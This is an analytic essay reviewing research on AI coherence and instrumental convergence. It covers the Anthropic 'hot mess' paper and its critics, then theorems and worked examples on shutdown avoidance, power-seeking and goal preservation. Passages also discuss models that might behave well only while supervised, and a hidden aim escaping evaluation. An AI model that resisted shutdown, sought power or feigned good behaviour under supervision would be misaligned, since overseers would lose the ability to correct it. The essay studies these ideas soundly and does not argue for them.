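Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that their technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting. He also argues that the paper and the blog post about it confuse this definition with the ordinary meaning of the word.

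The example of the two models supports the second objection. Most people would call the stronger model more coherent, because it is right more often and its answers vary less, but it scores twice as high on the paper's measure of incoherence. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a co-author of the paper accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The researchers later revised the blog post to clarify that they measure only the share of error due to variance.

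The first objection goes too far, because if a model is going to fail, it matters whether a thousand copies will fail in the same way. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone. A co-author replied that it should, to some extent, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary across copies and over time.

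That reply assumes that the errors in these experiments resemble the pursuit of wrong goals, but most of them are wrong answers to exam questions and failed software tests. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in physics counts as biased, but it may just have learned a false fact. A model with a hidden aim could answer every exam question correctly, and the measure would not detect the aim. The co-author says that such a model would count as biased, which is true when it acts on its aim, but these tests give it few chances to do so.

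Hägele and colleagues also say that their conclusion would reverse if developers trained a model towards an objective that differs from what they want. Greater capability would then remove variance and other errors, but the model would keep pursuing the wrong objective. Suppose the stronger model's squared bias of 0.05 comes entirely from a badly chosen objective. If further improvement reduces its variance from 0.05 to 0.01, its error-incoherence falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. The benchmarks in the study have clear right answers, so they can't show how common this case will be.

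The two sides also disagree about how to count the evidence on model size. RobertM wrote that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. A co-author answered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of three settings, with a mixed result in the third. Those two settings are the synthetic optimiser and a survey of 15 people. In the survey, four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations, five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

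However, the survey asked about coherence in several ways at once, including whether a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. One commenter pointed out that this favours anything with simple aims, such as a thermostat, over a company like Google that skilfully pursues many aims. The survey and the synthetic optimiser are therefore weak grounds for expecting error-incoherence to rise with intelligence. Only the mixed result comes from comparing language models of different sizes.

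*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would also fit the results. The effect of accuracy on error-incoherence gives some independent support to this objection for the results on model size. But accuracy doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. That difference is the hot mess paper's strongest finding, though the models tested date from 2025 and are now well behind the best.

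### What rises with capability

| Measure | How researchers varied capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in stated preferences | Size and MMLU score | Fewer cycles in more capable models |
| Response to improved options | Size within GPT-5.4, and reasoning | No steady effect of size, and usually a gain from reasoning |
| Stability in choices between gambles | Generation and size of OpenAI models | Mostly rises, but Claude Opus 5 is less stable than its rivals |
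| Error-incoherence | Size within a family | Falls on easy questions, and is level or often rises on hard ones |

Preference coherence therefore tends to rise with capability when questions are short and the options clearly different, or when a simple calculation settles the choice. It is much less dependable when one option is only slightly improved. None of the four studies has a limiting quantity like the number of coin tosses. Model size comes closest because parameters can be counted, but coherence doesn't rise steadily with size in the ladders. Generations of models may differ in size, training data and training methods, so a trend across generations doesn't show which of these caused it.

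### From stated choices to actions

A ranking based on many answers may be a poor guide to what a model does on one occasion. If a model picks one outcome over another 76 per cent of the time, its average preference is clear, but it still picks the other about a quarter of the time. It would follow its own ranking in all of ten independent choices like this only about 6 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues give an extreme example, chosen from their safety questions for its high variance. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers almost every time. Averaging its answers would make the model look indifferent, but each copy might act on whichever answer it happened to reach.

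The three preference studies also never require a model to give anything up. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would decide how many processors they received, and most models became more cautious in at least some cases. But the researchers only described these consequences, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. The preference studies also ask short, separate questions, so they don't measure whether a model changes during a long task. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that models' personas drift over long conversations and agentic sessions.

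SWE-bench tests a model's actions, but it measures whether the model achieves a goal that someone else has set. The block-building tests of goal-directedness have the same limit. Researchers could connect stated choices with actions by first fitting a model's utilities from its answers, then giving it long tasks in which it has to sacrifice one ranked outcome to get another, without asking which it prefers. They could check whether the utilities predict its actions better than the instructions alone do, and whether the predictions improve from weaker models to stronger ones.

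## Theorems on power-seeking and the number of available outcomes

An AI could have perfectly consistent preferences and still have no use for extra resources, so coherence alone doesn't imply instrumental convergence. Several theorists have tried to prove instrumental convergence separately, either by counting the goals that favour a strategy or by finding conditions under which that count doesn't matter.

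Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares took the second approach in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent's actions in one region can use up resources and produce others, which it can use elsewhere, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, such as a forest. If it can get more resources out of the forest than it puts in, and can use the surplus to gain utility somewhere else, then every optimal plan interferes with the forest. The result applies only if extra resources would help the agent and nobody makes them so hard to take that the agent wouldn't benefit.

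### Power as average attainable value

The best-known theorem, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019), does count goals. It uses a Markov decision process, which is a controlled Markov process, as in the theorem about world models, with a reward for each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. An optimal policy maximizes the total of these discounted rewards.

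In their main example, an agent in a hall has three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. The other two lead to rooms with two places each, and the agent can't return from either room to the hall. In the right room, it can stay in either place. In the left room, it can stay in only one of the places, though it can keep visiting the other.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

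Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy gets from there. The average covers a whole range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the first factor stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The table gives the power of each position if every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient.

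| Position | What the agent can do from there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one place, or alternate between two | 0.58 |
| Right room | Stay in either of two places | 0.67 |

A single random reward averages one half, while the larger of two averages two thirds. The agent has more power in the right room because it can pick the better place once it knows its goal.

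A single step that the agent can undo changes its power, in this sense, very little. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A patient agent can therefore gain or lose much power in one step only if that step is hard to reverse, as shutdown is.

### Counting permutations

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up in a workshop, in a library or shut down, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Of the six ways to assign them, two give the 10 to shutdown and four give it to the workshop or the library.

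The theorem generalises this. Suppose the possibilities that follow one action contain a copy of the possibilities that follow another, so that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, making the same swaps among its rewards produces one that favours the larger branch. So, under certain conditions on how the branches connect, at least as many permutations of a reward function favour the larger branch as the smaller. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the final outcomes need comparing, meaning states where the agent can stay and cycles it can repeat forever. Shutdown is one such outcome, so most permutations favour avoiding it when there are at least two others.

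However, an action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path can reach three end states and the other can reach two of them more directly. The first path leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only when the end state unique to it is the best, which happens a third of the time.

The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in the environment can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy. A count of permutations gives a probability only if we treat all of them as equally likely, and they accept that some are likelier than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards.

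### One shutdown state and n others

The simplest case shows what that assumption implies. Suppose an agent can stay for ever in a shutdown state or in any of n other end states. We draw the n + 1 rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. A patient agent goes to the state with the highest reward, and each state is equally likely to have it. The probability that the optimal policy avoids shutdown is therefore

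n / (n + 1).

The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is 75 per cent for n = 3 and 99 per cent for n = 99. The chance that it chooses shutdown falls as 1/(n + 1), much faster than the 1/√N rate for coin tosses. This version of instrumental convergence has a limiting quantity that we can count and an exact rate. Anyone can check it for small n by listing the permutations.

The probability that an agent avoids shutdown depends on how many reachable outcomes avoid it compared with how many involve it, not on the agent's intelligence. An agent might be able to shut down before or after finishing its work, and with or without leaving instructions for a successor. If its goals distinguish m outcomes that involve shutdown and n that avoid it, the probability of avoiding shutdown is n/(n + m). With 99 outcomes that avoid shutdown and 33 that involve it, the probability is 75 per cent.

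### When capability adds outcomes

Greater capability can increase n by helping an agent find outcomes it couldn't reach before. Turner and colleagues give an example with five end states. If the agent goes left, half its actions lead to one end state and half to another. If it goes right, it has an astronomically large number of actions. Two of these each lead to a different rare end state, and all the rest lead to the same common one. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach three of the five end states, but will practically never find the rare ones. An agent that knows where every action leads can reach all five. If we add a shutdown state to the example, this knowledge raises the probability of avoiding shutdown from 3/4 to 5/6.

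Learning the map also changes where the agent should go for more power. The ignorant agent can reach two end states on the left and one on the right. Learning the map raises the number on the right to three and leaves the left unchanged. An observer who knew the environment perfectly but misjudged what the agent knew would predict the wrong direction.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes a similar point about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards for reaching other rooms couldn't affect its behaviour. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much further, and developers can direct it towards many more outcomes by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms often seem impressive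 because people can redirect them in this way.

This is a good reason to expect the number of available outcomes to rise as general-purpose AI improves, but it doesn't apply to every improvement. A stronger chess engine can still only make legal moves, and an agent that can already reach every outcome in its environment gains none by planning better. Capability may also increase the number of outcomes compatible with shutdown, for example if a more skilful agent can arrange for its work to continue without it. The probability of avoiding shutdown rises only if the number of other outcomes grows by a larger factor.

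### If training favours shutdown

Now suppose that training makes shutdown the agent's favourite outcome with probability p, and otherwise leaves the rewards random as before. The probability of avoiding shutdown becomes

(1 − p) × n / (n + 1).

| Other end states, n | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 99 | 99% | 49.5% | 9.9% |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

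As n grows, the figure tends to 1 − p rather than 1, so the mix of goals limits how strong instrumental convergence can get. With p = 0.9, the most reliable prediction is that the agent will choose shutdown, however many alternatives it has.

Developers want an AI to keep working until someone tries to shut it down, and then to comply. They can't aim for p = 1 in all circumstances, because an AI that always preferred shutdown would switch itself off and do no work. We should therefore read p as the chance that the agent prefers shutdown when someone tries to shut it down.

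Training could push p either way. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a game-playing agent that learned to die on purpose before entering a level where points were initially harder to score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by contrast, argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high rewards and keep its goals.

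### Agents that don't optimise

The original theorem covers only optimal policies, and hardly any trained system is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose a system's parameters, such as its reward function, lead it to choose an outcome in a small set A. The system is retargetable from A to a larger set B if we can always rearrange those parameters in n ways that lead it to choose from B instead, without producing the same rearrangement twice. Each setting that favours A then has n settings of its own that favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements make B at least as likely as A.

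They illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can die by running into a ghost or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six settings. The table compares five ways of choosing. The "noisy" agent is more likely to pick better outcomes, and the "satisficer" picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Rule | Settings that favour survival | Ties | Settings that favour death | Average chance of survival |
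|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Minimise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Noisy | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from symmetry, because each outcome receives each utility equally often over the six settings. This is awkward for the claim that instrumental convergence strengthens with capability, because a perfect maximiser, averaged over all permutations, is no more likely to survive than an agent that picks its destination at random, or even one that tries to do as badly as possible. Better optimisation makes the choice in each setting more decisive but doesn't change the average. Capability affects the average only by allowing the agent to reach its chosen outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting driving to a random destination with turning the steering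 wheel at random.

The prediction also depends on whether the parameters assign reward to actions or to their results. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except down leads to death. If the moves themselves are rewarded, down is best in only a fifth of the permutations, so in most of them the best move leads to death. If the reward depends on what appears on the screen much later, most permutations favour staying alive, because a living player can reach many more screens. The same counting method therefore gives opposite predictions for agents that care about actions and agents that care about results. Instrumental convergence requires agents that care about results, and Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that an agent can be coherent without caring about them.

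Some systems aren't retargetable at all, such as an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its parameters are. Turner and Tadepalli list this as one case their results don't cover, and they say their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include the effect of training. They assume that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training.

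The proof swaps two rewards. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. In the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards for some other states repeatedly. Since no reward is negative, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of every such state whose repeated visits together count for more than one visit. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states therefore makes continuing optimal. Neither state appears in training, so the swap doesn't affect behaviour there, and the altered goal fits the training just as well. With n states available for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

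In this version, n also depends on the agent's patience. A state counts if the agent can expect more than one visit to it after discounting. For a state where the agent can remain forever, this means arriving within 22 steps if γ is 0.9, or 459 if γ is 0.99. An AI that gives more weight to the distant future would therefore have more reasons to stay switched on. Patience is distinct from intelligence, though training on longer tasks might increase both.

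The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. If the agent received a negative reward at each step, it could prefer to shut down early. More importantly, a random choice among compatible goals implies that the agent learns nothing about new states from old ones, whereas real networks generalise from features that situations share. Under this assumption, developers could reward the agent for accepting shutdown in a thousand situations, and its response in a new one would still be random.

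Krakovna and Kramar give the example of an agent trained to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training had left the goal ambiguous, as the theorem requires, but the agent still pursued something that had coincided with reward throughout training, rather than running to a random place. If accepting shutdown generalises in the same way, p could be high even in unfamiliar situations.

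*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more broadly that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these theorems in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on three challenges to the theorem of Turner and colleagues.

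Thorstad first separates claims that Bostrom's definition conflates. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires the agent to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent could pursue some power without pursuing that much.

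Thorstad first objects that the theorem concerns only avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. An agent could want power in that sense to help people, save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that seeking such power leads to accumulating resources at others' expense. Thorstad adds, citing Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

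This criticism is fair against any claim that the theorem proves catastrophe. But resistance to shutdown matters even without the further step, because people rely on shutdown to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. An agent that wanted to save whales and resisted shutdown would be a problem if its idea of saving whales were badly mistaken. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also deals with taking resources directly, although under its own assumptions.

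In the second challenge, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If the agent has 99 end states outside Dreamland and 9,900 inside, the same counting method gives it only about a 1 per cent probability of staying out. Either designers can remove the danger by offering agents Dreamland, or the counting argument is unreliable.

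A defender could answer that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and that an agent that wants paperclips would value all 9,900 states at about zero, so they should count as one outcome. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but points out that it abandons the way of counting that produced the original result. States outside may also resemble one another. If 50 of the 99 end states differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, their rewards rise and fall together, and the effective n is smaller than 99. The best reply is that the outside world contains outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how many paperclips exist. This is plausible, but it makes n depend on the agent's goals as well as the environment.

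Thorstad's third challenge is that we can't predict much about what an actual agent will do from facts about permuted goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, each extra crime would increase the number of permutations that favour crime. But the extra options hardly make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign values to these acts at random. He expects a superintelligent AI to learn, in a similar way, that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training is far from perfect.

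In terms of the formula above, Thorstad argues that p is high and that adding outcomes doesn't lower it. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the complaint that the original theorem leaves out training, but they do so by assuming that the agent learns nothing about new outcomes from training, which is the point in dispute. Turner replies more directly in his thesis that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, because it searches for plans that score well on its own objective.

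Some of Thorstad's evidence comes from language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can apply other values to a badly specified goal, which the simple agents in the theorems can't do. But GPT-4o was only stating what it would do in an imaginary case, with nothing at stake for it.

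If learning human values becomes easier as AI becomes more capable, p could rise along with n. The prediction that an AI will avoid shutdown would then become less reliable as capability grows, because extra outcomes can't raise the probability of avoiding shutdown above 1 − p. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* raises the concern that capable systems may instead learn to behave well only while they expect supervision. In that case, p could stay low while good behaviour in training made it look high.

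## How well instrumental goals predict an agent whose final goals are unknown

Counting the goals that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't tell an observer what a particular agent will do next, because the agent may face a different choice, or power may not be worth the effort of getting it. Like Thorstad, Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, but his reason is that the attempt has drawbacks. He is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, for example, because that would take time he values more than the money, and he might fail.

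Some people answer that a superintelligence could acquire such things at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume a superintelligence's costs will be low if we don't know what it wants. He is right that we don't know how much it would mind a delay, but a more able agent needs less time and fewer attempts, whatever it wants. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that these arguments depend on an account of what it means to promote a goal.

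### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, could want anything. Sia assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies her desires. An observer who knows nothing about her treats these numbers as independent random draws with the same average, each as likely to fall any given distance above the average as below it. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

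On these assumptions, if two acts have different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the draws, and it is as likely to be positive as negative because the draws are symmetric. This is true even if one act would seize a power station and the other would not.

With three or more acts, some can be likelier choices than others. Gallow shows this for normally distributed draws, and describes outcomes in such detail that no two acts can lead to the same one. If an act's possible outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each draw has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

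σ √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

Suppose Sia can choose between an act with one certain outcome, an act with two equally likely outcomes, and an act with four.

| Act | Standard deviation, in units of σ | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.50 | 29% |

An act with many possible outcomes tends to have an expected utility close to the average, so it is less often the best of the three. The percentages match those in Gallow's illustration. He compares this bias to people's preference for round numbers. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

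The bias is also limited, because an act has to beat every other act to be chosen and its chance of beating any one of them is only a half. Sia is therefore never more likely than not to choose a particular act. Gallow proves that each act has a minimum chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four. Greater ability doesn't necessarily make Sia easier to predict. If she could make the outcome of every act certain, all three standard deviations would be equal and each act would have a one-third chance of being chosen.

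### Plans with several choices

An agent pursues instrumental goals to put itself in a better position later, and examples with a single choice leave out much of this. In one of Gallow's sequential examples, Sia can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are 100 prizes and she must take the last one if she reaches it, the n/(n + 1) formula from the previous section gives a 99 per cent probability that she waits on the first day. She is biased towards waiting whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day by working out what she would do later.

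So near-certainty is possible in a game like this one. Gallow doubts that it extends to survival or power, because an option that *may* lead to more choices can also be dangerous. In his example, Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again.

Suppose she can play twice, once or not at all, and her values for the possible endings are independent and normally distributed. The probability that her best plan involves playing is then about 64 per cent. More possible rounds would make her more likely to play.

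Plans to gain power have a similar problem. In a reply about a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that Sia would be biased towards such plans because there are more of them, and against them because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The roulette result depends on the assumption that Sia's desires have no pattern. She is as likely to prefer being dead after one round as to prefer being alive, and how much she values one future can't be used to predict how much she values a very similar one. Making tea after gaining a fortune and making tea without one count as different outcomes, and their values to her are unrelated. Extra resources therefore can't make it easier for her to get something she already wanted.

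Gallow describes outcomes so finely because an agent that loves calculating digits of π might resent any interruption. But for many goals, most details of how an agent achieves them don't matter. His results show how little an observer can predict without assuming that any of these details are irrelevant.

### Ranking positions by power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) allows different choices to lead to the same final outcomes, so a better position can help an agent get something it already wants. Tarsney assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain its utilities won't change. Three conditions represent the observer's ignorance: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The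 utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for any way of ranking the positions an agent could reach. In a choice between two positions that the ranking compares, they are:

- **Weak convergence:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- **Strict convergence:** the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
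- **Absolute convergence:** the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions. In this framework, an agent's power is the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney examines four ways to define when one range is larger than another.

| The more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
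|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and at least one more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | Strict |

In the first row, the larger position lets an agent do everything the smaller one does, and some agents will prefer one of the extra lotteries. In the second, an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can always improve on the smaller position's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every such agent therefore chooses the larger position, and will accept at least a small loss or a small risk to reach it.

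Relabelling means swapping outcomes. Swapping Amsterdam with Cardiff turns a sure trip to Amsterdam into a sure trip to Cardiff, so a choice between Cardiff and Bangkok includes a relabelled copy of the Amsterdam trip. An observer who doesn't know which city a traveller likes best should expect the choice to be at least as attractive as the sure trip to Amsterdam, though some travellers like Amsterdam best and will prefer the sure trip.

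These results give some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival gives it at least as wide a range of lotteries. Free information can't narrow the range either, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may widen the range in every direction, although Tarsney says this requires quite a bit of idealisation. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so the first two rows rarely apply exactly.

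### Two options that different goals rank oppositely

Tarsney proves that no ranking of *every* pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. A small version of the proof uses a draw that decides which of four cities a traveller will visit. With a veto, the traveller removes one city, and each of the other three has a one-third chance. With a loaded draw, the traveller picks one city to have a one-half chance, and each of the others has a one-sixth chance.

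| Traveller | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the loaded draw |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three cities worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one city worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please traveller mainly wants to avoid the one bad city, and the hard-to-please traveller wants the best chance of the one good city. An observer may know that each city is equally likely to be a traveller's favourite without knowing which type of traveller is more common. Nearly all travellers choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the loaded draw if nearly all are hard to please. Any ranking that compares the two options is therefore wrong for one of these populations.

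Now suppose we improve the loaded draw by raising q, the probability that the traveller gets the city they pick. The other three cities share the remaining probability equally. At q = 1 the traveller can be sure of any city, which is what Tarsney calls absolute power. The traveller then has every option the veto offers, because they can still choose at random among three cities. When q is just below 1, the loaded draw can closely approximate all the veto's lotteries.

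We can calculate how quickly goals come to agree if we assume that the four utilities are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On a scale where the best city is worth 1 and the worst 0, let the other two be worth a and b. The traveller prefers the loaded draw if

q + (1 − q)(a + b)/3 > (1 + a + b)/3,

which simplifies to a + b < 3 − 1/q. For q of at least one half, the probability of this is

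1 − ½((1 − q)/q)².

| Chance of the chosen city, q | Random goals that favour the loaded draw | Its value to the easy-to-please traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 0.997 |

At q = 50%, the observer can predict no better than chance. At q = 90%, the prediction fails for about one goal in 160. The prediction becomes more reliable as the traveller's control grows, at the rate given by the formula.

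But this rate depends on the assumed mix of goals, and no single rate holds for every population that meets the three conditions. A traveller who values the two middle cities at 0.99 prefers the veto until q exceeds about 98 per cent. The perfectly easy-to-please traveller in the last column prefers it until q reaches 100 per cent, although the difference becomes tiny. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they require precise assumptions about how likely each utility function is.

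Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every expected utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

How well instrumental goals predict an agent's behavior therefore depends on its control over outcomes, which isn't the same as its intelligence. Among many capable agents, even the most powerful may have no prospect of near-absolute power, and seeking it may rule out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life. If all the agents improve together, none of them necessarily gets closer to controlling the outcome.

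### Cost, risk and easily satisfied goals

The traveller gets the loaded draw for nothing, but power usually has a price. Suppose an attempt to gain power succeeds with probability s and costs the agent c in utility whether it succeeds or not. Success brings the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and failure brings its worst, worth 0. If the agent can expect a utility of w without trying, the attempt is worthwhile only if

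s > w + c.

| Expected utility without the attempt, w | Chance of success needed if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | More than 15% |
| 0.50 | More than 55% |
| 0.90 | More than 95% |
| 0.97 | No chance is high enough |

Greater capability can make an attempt to gain power more attractive by raising s and lowering c. But it can also raise w, because a more capable agent may achieve more of what it wants by ordinary means. Suppose an agent has w = 0.5 and s = 0.3, and greater capability raises s to 0.9. The agent should now make the attempt if w is still 0.5, but not if w has also risen to 0.9. So greater capability strengthens the prediction that an agent will seek power only if it improves the agent's prospects of gaining power by more than it improves the agent's prospects without that power.

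With some final goals, an agent would gain almost nothing from pursuing the usual instrumental goals. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

However, an easily satisfied goal isn't always a safeguard, because a nearly satisfied maximiser will still seek power if it has little to lose by trying. If a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off, apart from the loss c from making the attempt, the condition becomes s(1 − w) > c. With w = 0.97 and c = 0.001, a 4 per cent chance of success is enough. This is why Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

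Tarsney accepts these limits and says that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's objection to treating catastrophe as the default is compatible with this, because an outcome can be too uncertain to count as the default and still be likely enough to justify precautions.

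An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney says this possibility rules out absolute convergence, because a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit. He thinks weak and strict convergence might still hold, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers can deliberately train an AI to be averse to power, and an observer who knows how they trained it knows something about its goals.

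Even an agent that seeks power need not try to take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone likes the same toppings and would defer to anyone who suggested something different. Each person has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person has the power to get a topping only if the others can't prevent it.

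### Keeping one's present goals

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. She may care whether her desires change, so taking the first prize with new desires is a different outcome from taking it with her old ones. She therefore compares the single outcome of changing her desires with the better of the two outcomes available if she keeps them. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability two thirds.

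That calculation assumes Sia judges the future by the desires she has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

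For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday, so she didn't turn down any cake while she had the goal.

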